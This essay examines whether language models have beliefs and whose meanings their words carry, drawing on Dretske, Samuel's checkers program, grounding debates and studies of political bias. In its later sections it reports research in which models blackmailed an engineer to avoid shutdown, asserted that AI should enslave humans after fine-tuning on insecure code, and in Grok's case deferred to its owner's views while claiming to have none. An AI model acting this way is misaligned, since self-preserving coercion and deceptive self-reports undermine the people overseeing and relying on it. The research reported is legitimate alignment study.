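Dretske accepted that the swampman would have no beliefs, and later defended this with an example about a car. Suppose the fuel gauge in your car is stuck, and lightning assembles an exact copy of the car in a junkyard, with its needle stuck in the same place. Your gauge is broken, but the copy's isn't, because nothing in that car was ever for measuring fuel. So two things with identical parts can differ in whether they work properly, because they have different pasts.

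This explains why the copy couldn't make mistakes, but it is less convincing about his trip to the tap. His inner states combine as beliefs do and get him the water, and a functionalist requires nothing more for belief. The disagreement is also smaller in practice than it looks, because once the swampman has found water a few times, he has begun to learn, and his states can start to acquire jobs in the way Dretske describes.

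In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply the example to a language model that has never seen any text, but whose random starting numbers happen to match those of a fully trained model. They conclude that its states would not be about anything, although even a little training would start to change this.

If someone copies a trained model onto a second computer, the copy has its parameters because training produced them in the original. The copy didn't learn anything itself, but its past includes that learning. Anyone who denied that the copy had beliefs because the learning happened on another machine would need to explain why the location mattered.

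### What Samuel's program learned

Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which he described in detail in 1959, is a good test for Dretske's theory because we know fairly exactly what Samuel put in. To judge a position, it added up scores for a number of features, such as control of the centre of the board and freedom to move:

$$V = P + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_{16} f_{16}$$

Each $f$ measures how much a feature favours the program, and each $w$ is the weight the program gives that feature. $P$ is a score for having more pieces than the opponent.

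The program learned by comparing its score for a position with the score it found by looking ahead. Suppose it scores the present position at 20, then looks several moves ahead, assuming that both sides play well, and reaches a position that scores 32. The first score was apparently too low. Features that favoured the program in the present position were good signs on this occasion, and features that counted against it were misleading. The program kept a record of how often each feature pointed the right way and set the weights accordingly. It learned while playing against another version of itself, which kept its weights fixed during a game. When the learning version won, the other version copied its weights.

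| Part of the program | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The rules of draughts | Samuel |
| A list of 38 possible features | Samuel |
| Looking ahead, and the method for adjusting weights | Samuel |
| The score for having more pieces | Samuel, who did not let learning change its weight |
| Which 16 features to use at a given time | Learning |
| How much weight to give each of them, and whether to count it as good or bad | Learning |

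The fixed score for pieces mattered because, without it, the program could have made its present and later judgements agree perfectly by scoring every position zero. Having more pieces usually leads to winning, so Samuel's fixed score directed the learning towards winning. When long sessions of self-play made the program worse, he sometimes had to step in and reset its largest weight to zero.

The program could already compute the number that stood for freedom to move before learning gave it any weight, just as the rat's brain state occurred before it affected the bar. If learning then gives the number a large weight because positions with more freedom keep turning out well, the number starts to affect which moves the program makes, and it does so because of what it indicates about the board. Samuel wrote the routine that computes the number, but the rat didn't design its eyes either, and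 Dretske's account doesn't require a learner to have built its own detectors.

On this reading, the program's state represents its freedom to move, and that meaning is the state's own. A more interesting candidate for a belief is that freedom to move is worth more than control of the centre. Samuel didn't write that into the program and might have disagreed with it. But it exists only in the relative sizes of two weights, which in Dretske's terms connect indicators to behaviour and don't indicate anything about the current board. His account therefore explains how a state that Samuel designed could have a meaning of its own better than it explains the opinion that is most clearly not Samuel's.

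The comparison with the rat also fails because the rat wants food, while extra pieces were of use to the program only because Samuel had made them count. His reply to Wiener, that a machine's aims are its programmer's, remains plausible here even if the program discovered for itself which features serve those aims.

Wiener also noticed a limit on the learning. The program was clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent because it used the same strategy whether the board was nearly empty or full. It could change its weights but couldn't create new features. Samuel wanted a program that could, but he had no satisfactory way to build one.

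### Weights that nobody wrote

A language model does develop its own features. Engineers decide how its parts are connected and then fill it with random numbers, also called weights. In the first stage of training, each time the model predicts the next token, the training procedure changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss:

$$L = -\ln p(\text{actual next token})$$

The loss is about 4.6 if the model gave the right token a probability of 1 per cent, and about 0.7 if it gave it 50 per cent. Repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce this loss across an enormous amount of text produces a model that predicts well.

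GPT-3, a model from 2020, had over a hundred billion weights. Setting them by hand at one per second would have taken more than three thousand years. The engineers chose the rule for changing the weights, and other people wrote the text the model learned from, but nobody chose the weights themselves or decided what any of them should stand for.

The comparison with Carbonell, who chose what his program's symbols stood for, fits less well here. Suppose training produces a state that occurs when a passage is about France and that makes "Paris" more likely after "the capital is". Training gave the state that influence because doing so improved the model's predictions, and no engineer had to know the state existed. By Dretske's test, this case looks more like the rat's than the thermostat's.

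But it isn't clear whether the state indicates France or only that words like "Seine" and "baguette" have just appeared. The rat was in the same box as the light, while the model has only received text.

### One program, many authors

Even a hand-written program could be hard to attribute to one person. Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, attacked the view that a computer does only what its programmer told it to do. He objected that "There isn't any one programmer." Several people might work on a large program from different terminals, each adding corrections for the cases they had tried, and the program could improve even though none of them understood the whole.

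Still, a particular person typed each line of Minsky's programs. A language model has many more authors, and they contribute different things. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how many people live in a small Finnish town. The writer of a web page knew the answer. The engineers who built the model had probably never heard of the town. A rater the developer paid to compare answers may have taught the model to reply with only the number, without having any opinion about which number was right. Someone else may have written the rater's guidelines.

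The phrase "the programmer's beliefs" doesn't refer to any one person's beliefs. It might mean the engineers' beliefs, but the engineers don't have views on most of the topics the model's output covers. The people who wrote the training text do, but they disagree with one another.

If a model adopts the majority view on each question, it may end up with a combination of beliefs that none of the writers holds. Suppose three people write about the Panama Canal treaty. One thinks it is legal and affordable but won't keep the canal open. Another thinks it is legal and will keep the canal open but costs too much. The third thinks it is affordable and will keep the canal open but breaks the law. Two of the three support each claim, so such a model would hold that the treaty is legal, is affordable and will keep the canal open, which none of them believes.

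The borrowing view is compatible with this, since the words could still get their meaning from a shared language, as with the proof of Khot's conjecture. But it needs an explanation of how meaning gets from all those people into text that none of them wrote.

### Libraries and librarians

Lederman and Mahowald use the name "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models are more like libraries than librarians. A library contains meaningful sentences but doesn't mean anything by them, whereas a librarian can tell you what she thinks. On this view, a model's text can have meaning only in the way a copy does.

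The problem is that models write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald start with much simpler programs to see how a new sentence could still get its meaning from old ones. One program picks words at random from human writing. Each word it prints still means something, because it is a copy of a word that someone used. But if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they think the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words are in that order only by chance.

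A program that copies human sentences but replaces each name with another might turn the line about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false, and perhaps nobody had ever had the thought before, but it still means something. The name comes from one place and the rest of the sentence from another, and the program reliably preserves the structure that joins them.

Correct grammar isn't enough to give a sentence meaning, as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" shows. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a language model carries over intelligibility from its training text. A model trained on intelligible text produces intelligible text, and it would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Because of this dependence, a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the training text even though no particular person meant it.

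This is a good defence of the library view, but Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for it. They asked ChatGPT to choose a historical person, make up a new name for them, and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. ChatGPT described "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But presumably nobody in the training text had called him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses.

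A model might also draw a new picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts. Even the things it named would then not have existed during training. Lederman and Mahowald argued about what would follow if models could do this, but didn't establish how reliably models could do it.

A defender of the library view can look for human intentions somewhere other than the training text. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

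- **The raters.** Their feedback might connect a model's words to things. But a model that has had no such feedback also writes sensible text, and could probably coin names as well.
- **The engineers.** A precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its maker intended all its readings to count as temperatures. But if one team built a model for conversation, and another built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the first model's names referred to anything.
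- **The person who asks.** She may intend the new name to stand for whoever the facts fit. But a random process could happen to produce the same request with nobody behind it, and the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald think this is the library view's best option. But a reader would understand a sentence that the wind had drawn in the sand just as easily, and that sentence means nothing.

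Bertram Raphael's 1964 question-answering program, which Minsky discusses in the same 1967 paper, suggests another reason for caution. The program kept track of facts that people typed in. When someone told it that a boy was just to the left of "the table", it replied that G02840 was a table. It had made up a name for a table that nobody had named, and it could use the name to keep track of where things were. Few people would conclude that the program had intentions, because Raphael had written the rule for labelling new objects and meant the labels to stand for them.

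Nobody wrote a rule like that for ChatGPT. It learned to keep a name attached to a person from text in which people did the same. Coining a name is not enough to show that a program has intentions, but we can't explain ChatGPT's names in the same way as those of Raphael's program, by saying that the programmer intended them.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* gives the library view a harsher way out, denying that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone. It holds that speakers often need specific intentions to settle what their words refer to, even if they couldn't express those intentions. This seems likely for a newly coined name, which has no established use to settle its reference. The paper also discusses an earlier proposal by Cappelen and Dever, that a system can refer to the main source of its information. On that proposal, "Marion Starlight" could refer to Robespierre,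 since the facts about Marion Starlight came from books about him. But the proposal wouldn't help with a picture that the model had just drawn.

Lederman and Mahowald base their advice to anyone who takes interpretationism seriously on coined names. The simplest explanation of the model's answers is that it intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Asking the model whether Marion Starlight knew Danton or ever visited America would test this explanation further. If the model used the name consistently, it would answer as it would about Robespierre.

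### Whether training connects a model to the world

A new name can refer to Robespierre only if something connects the model to Robespierre. In 1990, the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every entry leads to more Chinese, so the learner never gets from the symbols to the things they stand for. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can solve their version of the problem without cameras or bodies.

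*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), in its final version, sets two conditions for an inner state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing through some chain of causes, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. These conditions are close to Dretske's account of the rat.

Models can meet the causal condition because they learn from what people who have seen fires write about fire. The chain is long, but people often rely on long chains too, since most of us know about quarks and ancient cities only from books and teachers. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in a later blog post that models, unlike animals, depend on such chains for everything.

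Selection is the harder part. Ordinary next-token training rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that this first stage of training would not discourage false outputs for being false. Later training does, and Coelho Mollo and Millière rest their main argument on it. If raters reward accurate answers, states that carry accurate information survive because they carry it. Such a state can also be wrong about the world, not just different from the text.

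Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more tentative argument about the first stage. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. They cite a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It developed internal states that matched the positions of the pieces, and when researchers altered those states, its predictions changed to match. But Othello has a few strict rules, unlike most writing, so they claim only that models track situations in some limited areas.

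Grindrod's objection to the main argument is that it would be odd for a relatively minor final stage of training to determine whether a model's states are about anything, when the model was already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and being about something are separate matters, since some very simple animals have states that are about things. That seems right, though it has a strange consequence, which they accept. If a model had only the first stage of training and by sheer luck ended up with exactly the same weights as a model that had both, some of its states would lack a meaning that the other model's identical states had. This will bother anyone who disliked Dretske's answer about the swampman.

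### Borrowing from the raters

The most direct reply is in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (Cojocariu, 2026), which concludes that a model borrows its connection to the world from the people who rate its answers. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the world corrects it directly. When a model outputs something false, a rater compares the answer with her own beliefs and gives it a low score. The rater is the one connected to the world, and the model receives only her score.

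He illustrates the difference with settlers on Mars who bring a language model from Earth. The settlers' words change as they adapt to weak gravity and airless plains, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. He says the model's states follow text about a world, not the world around it.

The example is unfair to models in one way, because people have written a great deal about Mars, and a model trained on that writing would be unlikely to recommend a walk there without a spacesuit. More importantly, plenty of human beliefs don't respond to their objects either. If Shakespeare were found alive in a cave, you would go on believing he was dead until somebody told you. If a belief has to respond to its object in order to be about it, most of what we learn at school doesn't qualify either. Cojocariu can reply that a child has already met cats and dogs before she hears about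 Shakespeare, whereas the model has had no such contact with anything.

His point about raters is stronger, and Fodor's frog helps to explain it. Small dark things in the frog's pond are usually flies, and answers that raters approve of are usually true. But if nearly all raters believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, they will reward a model for agreeing. So one could say that training selects for states that track what raters will accept rather than what is true. The difference shrinks when raters check an answer carefully before scoring it, because their approval then depends on the facts.

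Developers also reward models for answers that a computer can check, such as code that passes a set of tests. No rater has to approve the code, and a model can't pass by repeating a common mistake. People still chose the tests, but the experimenter also chose the rat's light and food. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention newer systems that learn to control robots from images, movements and results. Training favours some of these systems' inner states because those states help produce the right outcome in the physical world, which makes the systems more like the frog.

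In a comment on the same post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how this differs from an ordinary industrial controller. Engineers tune a controller until it behaves well, so its settings are also there because they guide successful behaviour, and a person judges the success. Dretske's distinction partly answers him. Someone who tunes a controller directly usually knows what each setting does and chooses it for that reason, as with the thermostat, whereas nobody knew what the Othello model's states would stand for until researchers studied them. But Kryszak is right that people decide what counts as success in both cases, and learning doesn't remove that difference between a program and a rat.

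Coelho Mollo and Millière address whether a model's states can have a meaning that doesn't depend on an interpreter, without claiming that a model with grounded states has a mind or understands anything. If states can have such a meaning, it may not be one that any author had in mind. In their blog post they suggest that a model's states might be partly or wholly "alien", and divide up the world differently from human concepts. Suppose training produced a state that occurred with passages whose writers were tired and working from someone else's notes, because such passages contain a particular mix of mistakes. The state would carry information about people as well as words. But the writers wouldn't have been thinking about their tiredness, and the engineers and raters might never have thought of that combination.

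## How far developers decide what a model professes

If a language model's beliefs are only those of its makers, what it professes about politics or religion should match their views, or at least their instructions. Researchers can test this without settling whether the model believes anything. They can compare its answers with its makers' views and instructions, or change its training and see whether the answers change.

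What a model professes is what it outputs when someone asks. Joseph, Williams and Lazer (2026), in *A conceptual framework for ideology beyond the left and right*, treat a stated position as behaviour and not as part of the speaker's ideology, even for a person answering a survey. A voter might tell a pollster that she supports police reform, mainly because her friends do. Similarly, a model's answers could match its developers' views for reasons largely unrelated to those views.

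### Nineteen models describe four thousand people

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models from eight countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. They asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people. They avoided direct political questions because models answer these inconsistently and small changes in wording affect the result.

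For Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about American surveillance, the prompt was "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the researchers showed the same model its description, attributed it to an unnamed "someone", and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Claude rated its own description neutral.

The researchers did this in late 2024 in the six official languages of the United Nations, using each model only in the languages it supported, which gave 77 combinations of model and language. They threw out refusals and descriptions that didn't fit the person, leaving about 257,000 of the 307,000 responses. They also had GPT-4 tag each person with causes he or she was known for supporting or opposing, and averaged the ratings for each of 61 tags. Snowden's tags included support for human rights and opposition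 to the United States.

The differences between regions were mostly as expected. Western models were relatively favourable to people known for supporting human rights, equality and minority groups. The researchers also compared American models prompted in English with Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The people the American models portrayed much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were more favourable mostly to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

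One dimension, running roughly from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation among the 77 combinations. This percentage shows that the differences follow a pattern but does not measure their size, since it would be the same if all the models were twice as close together. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, as saying in an interview that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation". He thought they could still matter because so many people use these models.

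The study's title goes further than its design supports, because nobody asked staff at companies such as Google or Alibaba for their own views of figures such as Snowden. De Bie claimed that the models' views align with what people commonly think their creators' views are. Google's Gemini did favour progressive figures, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured figures associated with national sovereignty. But the models from Anthropic and OpenAI were similar to Grok, and Meta's were more like Gemini, which is not what the companies' reputations would suggest.

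Teuken, a German model, most clearly matched its developers' intentions. They wanted it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, and it stood out as one of the most progressive models in French and Spanish.

### What the training text contributes

A Chinese model might favour Chinese leaders because its Chinese training text does, regardless of its engineers' views. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that region and language are hard to separate. YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so Russian may make up a larger share of its training text than of Claude's.

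The researchers reply that models from the same country differ even when they answer in the same language, so developers' choices must matter too. That seems right, but those choices include the training text, and most companies don't disclose enough for outsiders to separate its effects from those of later training. The researchers did not set out to identify the causes of these differences.

Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues studied the influence of training text more directly in research published in *Nature* and described in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. They searched a large open collection of training text for phrasing from Chinese state-coordinated media and found substantial overlap in more than 3.1 million documents. These made up about 1.64 per cent of the collection's Chinese-language text, over 40 times the share from Chinese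 Wikipedia. Only about 12 per cent of them came from known government or news sites, so the material had evidently spread well beyond those sites.

The researchers then added scripted news stories to the training of a small open model. Its answers were more favourable than the unmodified model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese media had less effect, and ordinary Chinese text from the web had the least. This is much better evidence of a cause than a comparison between finished models, because the researchers changed only the training text.

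The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked those models the same questions in two languages. Human raters judged the Chinese answer to be more favourable to China than the English one 75.3 per cent of the time, but for questions that weren't about China, the result was no different from chance. Across 37 countries, models portrayed governments with stronger control of the media more favourably in the local language than in English, though this is only a correlation. The researchers report that their results hold on the latest models.

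If the researchers are right, the people who shape what a chatbot says include propaganda officials who may never have thought about chatbots. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, stressed that the findings don't show that AI companies wanted to please the officials' governments. An American engineer might help build a model that repeats a scripted news story's claims in Chinese, even if the engineer disagrees with all of them.

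Users also influence what models profess. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* describes tests on Brazilian politics in which models shifted toward the user's described political leaning, whether left or right. This resembles the switch that turned POLITICS from a conservative into a liberal, except that nobody seems to have designed it. It also limits what we can conclude from Buyl and colleagues' results, since their prompts gave the models no information about who was asking.

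### Grok looks up its owner's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within days, The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reported that the chatbot would sometimes search online for Musk's position before giving an opinion. The data scientist Jeremy Howard had asked it about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of the 64 citations in its answer concerned Musk's views. According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), TechCrunch then got similar results on several other controversial topics.

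In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking the chatbot which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and requesting a one-word answer. Its displayed reasoning began with a statement that it had no personal opinions. Grok then searched Musk's posts on X for words such as "Israel" and "Gaza", and answered "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked which side *one* should support, Grok ran ordinary searches and produced a long comparison of the arguments.

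Willison got Grok to print its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, and found no instruction to consult Musk. On controversial questions, the prompt called for sources representing all sides. He guessed that Grok searched for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it had the information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI.

xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July and added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A follow-up note by Willison (2025) records another new instruction, which told Grok to trust its "own knowledge and values" when someone asked about its identity or preferences. The company commented in the prompt that following its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking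 AI", and that it was working on a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

Grok's answer to Willison followed its owner's opinions even though its written instructions discouraged this. It is a poor example of a model taking on its owner's beliefs, however, because Grok apparently had no settled view on the question. If Musk had posted the opposite that morning, the answer might well have changed without any change to the model. Similarly, when a press officer checks what the minister has said before replying to a journalist, we don't learn the press officer's own opinion from the reply.

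xAI's remedy was to tell Grok to think independently, which is odd because Grok would then be following xAI's instruction. But the instruction might still work, since some children do think for themselves after their parents tell them to.

### Writing down the values a model should have

Anthropic tries to shape its models' values, and it publishes the values it is aiming for. In January 2026 it released *Claude's new constitution*, a document of about 20,000 words that it describes as its vision for Claude's character and behaviour. Anthropic uses the document when the model learns from example answers and when it learns from scores. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's personality, discusses this on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026).

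A constitution of this kind sets out what a company wants its model to value, which may differ from what its staff value. An employee with firm views on abortion might still want Claude to present both sides fairly. Anthropic's constitution also includes a rule that few of the company's staff would adopt for their own lives. Claude should, for now, put not undermining human oversight above its other ethical aims, because training may have left it with flawed values.

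The company warned that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own experiments on which kinds of training carry over to new situations. The experiments used fictional dilemmas in which the model could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically an average of 22 per cent of the time across three such tests. The researchers then trained it further in different ways.

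| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Unethical choices afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also discuss the ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice | 3 million | about 1% |

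Surprisingly, thousands of examples of resisting almost the same temptation helped little. The examples of advice worked much better, although in them the model only talked about somebody else's problem. Their quality mattered a great deal. It was essential to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the rate was 19 per cent.

In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The researchers think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than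 Claude. If they are right, novelists influenced those answers more than Anthropic did.

Training a model on dilemmas like those in the test can also make the training look more successful than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from the training examples it misbehaved much more often than later models.

Most of the experiments used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and a limited set of tests, so the figures for the better methods may not hold for newer models or in ordinary use.

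Explanations may help because an example of good behaviour usually fits more than one value. An assistant that refuses to write a false reference for a job applicant might be acting on a concern for honesty or on a rule against annoying employers. Fodor's frog presented the same problem, because we couldn't tell from what it caught whether it was aiming at flies or at small dark things. A document that gives the reason for the behaviour could favour one interpretation over the other. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this. They trained models on documents about the values the models were meant to have, then on examples of good behaviour, and found that two models given identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents were different.

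Developers who write such documents also depend on what a model has already learned from people outside the company. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* points out that written principles can guide a model only if it understands words such as "helpful" and "harmless", which it learns from human text.

### Training that changed more than anyone wanted

Developers can also accidentally change what a model professes. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security flaws without warning them. The examples contained no politics or ethics, but the model began to give alarming answers to unrelated questions, sometimes declaring that AI systems should enslave human beings. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when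 the user in the training examples asked for flawed code to teach a security class.

The flawed code was nearly the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the examples suggested about the assistant writing it. Training on deceptive code may have strengthened a general tendency to act like someone with bad intentions. The researchers caused the model to profess opinions they neither held nor asked for.

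Models' claims about consciousness may be connected with their other answers in a similar way. In July 2026, Kim, Street and colleagues, in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, described experiments on three small models. They didn't train the models to claim consciousness, but altered the numbers inside them while they ran. First they recorded a model's internal activity on text that affirmed its consciousness and on text that denied it. They took the difference between the two averages, scaled it to length 1, and called the result a consciousness vector:

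$$\hat v = \frac{\mu_{\text{affirm}} - \mu_{\text{deny}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{affirm}} - \mu_{\text{deny}} \rVert}$$

Then, as the model produced each answer, they added a multiple of this vector to its activity $x$, which became $x + c\hat v$. The number $c$ controls the size of the change.

In a separate test, they removed a different direction, associated with refusing harmful requests, to estimate what safety training had been suppressing. The table shows the models' ratings of how much mind various things have, from 0 to 10, alongside the average ratings from 500 people in the United States.

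| Rated item | Unaltered models | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Natural things other than animals, such as the ocean | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Human beings | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |

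The researchers had chosen settings that produced a rise of this sort in the models' ratings of themselves, so the changes in the other rows are more interesting. Professed belief in God also rose, from 4.58 to 5.01 on a scale from 1 to 6. On whether there is life after death, where −1 is a firm no and +1 a firm yes, the unaltered models averaged −0.73, the altered models +0.53, and people +0.61. Across 95 survey questions about religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom, the altered models' answers were closer overall to those of the American public. Their scores on tests of reasoning about other people's thoughts stayed about the same.

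But the claim that this "restores human beliefs" fits the survey questions much better than it fits the table. People rated technology at 1.86, almost exactly as the unaltered models did, whereas the altered models rated it at 6.82, nearly as high as they rated human beings. The altered models came closer than the unaltered ones to people's ratings only for animals. Since the altered models rated almost everything near 7, the vector may partly have made them more inclined to give high ratings. The steady ratings for human beings don't rule this out, because they were already at 7.

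Removing the refusal direction is also only a rough substitute for comparing a model that has had safety training with one that hasn't. Kim and colleagues say they haven't shown that claims about consciousness cause the other changes. Still, the results make it unlikely that a developer can adjust what a small model outputs about its own mind without changing anything else.

### Reading a model's claims about itself

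Developers often train chatbots not to claim consciousness. A chatbot trained this way would presumably deny being conscious even if it were, so its denial is poor evidence that it isn't. A claim to be conscious is no better as evidence if someone has pushed the chatbot towards making it, as Kim and colleagues did.

Another reason for caution is that, in all three conditions, the models' ratings of themselves did not differ significantly from their ratings of chatbots in general. This would be expected if the models had no special access to their own case and were applying a general view about chatbots, though it doesn't prove that.

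Claims about opinions and values are easier to check than claims about consciousness. Grok's displayed reasoning included a statement that it had no personal opinions, and a moment later Grok named a side. Kutasov and colleagues worry that a model could memorise the constitution without adopting its values, and so describe them perfectly but still blackmail the engineer. Researchers can look for this by testing the model in situations that its training didn't cover. There is no similar test for consciousness, because nobody agrees on what a conscious model would do differently.

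### Influence, agreement and meaning

Developers clearly influence what their models profess, and the experiments that changed the training show this better than comparisons between companies do. But developers don't control what a model professes the way an author controls a character's lines. Anthropic, for example, had to experiment to find out that 3 million tokens of advice had a larger effect than 30 million tokens of examples that addressed the problem directly. People outside the company, such as state news editors and science-fiction writers, also have some influence.

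The evidence that models share their makers' *opinions* is much weaker. Testing this properly would require surveying the engineers, executives and raters at several companies and comparing their answers with the models'. The staff would probably disagree with one another, so the researchers would also have to decide whose opinions counted. The companies' published intentions may well predict a model's answers better than anyone's private views do. Even if a model did acquire its opinions from its makers, it could hold them as its own, as a pupil can with what she learned from a teacher.

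None of these experiments tests whether the makers give a model's words their *meaning*. When Gemini describes a politician favourably and Grok describes her unfavourably, they disagree only if both descriptions are about the same woman. Buyl and colleagues had to assume this to compare the ratings. Similarly, when Waight and her colleagues made a model more favourable to the Chinese government, its answers were about that government both before and after. These experiments vary what models profess about the same subject, so they can't show how the models' words came to be about that subject.

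## Whether anything inside a language model works as a belief

Developers can change what a model claims to believe without anyone learning whether it actually believes it. According to functionalists, whether it does depends on whether some state inside the model plays the role of a belief. We mostly infer such states in people from what they say and do, but researchers can record the numbers inside a language model while it runs, change some of them, and see what happens to the output.

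Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that access to a model's internal states helps make up for a lack of other evidence. We can find out which of two things a person thinks more likely by offering her a choice between a dollar if the first is true and a dollar if the second is. This test doesn't work on a model, because a model has no use for the dollar.

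They also reject the argument that a model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next token. Training rewards prediction, but a model might predict well partly by keeping track of what is true. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and they did so partly by having accurate beliefs about things like where lions were. List draws on the same two philosophers to answer people who think a model's inconsistent answers show that it has no beliefs. List also agrees with the philosophers that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

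### Four tests for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests for whether a state inside a language model works as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Passing each is a matter of degree, and the better a state does overall, the more helpful it is to call it a belief.

Accuracy means that the state mostly matches the truth on questions the model ought to get right. If a state marks what the model takes to be true, it should mark "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false. The test has to use settled facts like these, because nobody could check whether the state marked "humans have free will" correctly. But many other properties coincide with truth on easy questions. A state that marked what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to verify online, would also pass this test.

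Coherence means that the state treats related sentences consistently. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". We can apply this test even when nobody knows the answer. For example, a coherent believer won't be confident both that the Milky Way has an odd number of stars and that it has an even number. The test is too weak by itself, because a state that marked what is true in a consistent novel would also pass.

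The test of uniformity requires the same sort of internal state to track truth on every subject. A state that tracked truth about the sizes of numbers but not about the locations of cities would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for our convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject might have beliefs in some sense, but we would have trouble finding them.

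Use means that the state helps determine the model's output, as a belief would. Suppose someone tells a model that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then find the state that marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, shift it towards false, and ask again. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using that state. If they did the same to "75 is bigger than 50", the model might recommend a $75 record player over a $50 one on the grounds that it is cheaper.

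### Reading a model's activity with a probe

A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that tries to work out from the model's internal activity what it takes to be true. Researchers run the model on hundreds of sentences whose truth they know, record its activity at the end of each, and adjust the probe until it separates the true ones from the false. The probes that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained have this form:

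$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = w \cdot (h - \mu)$$

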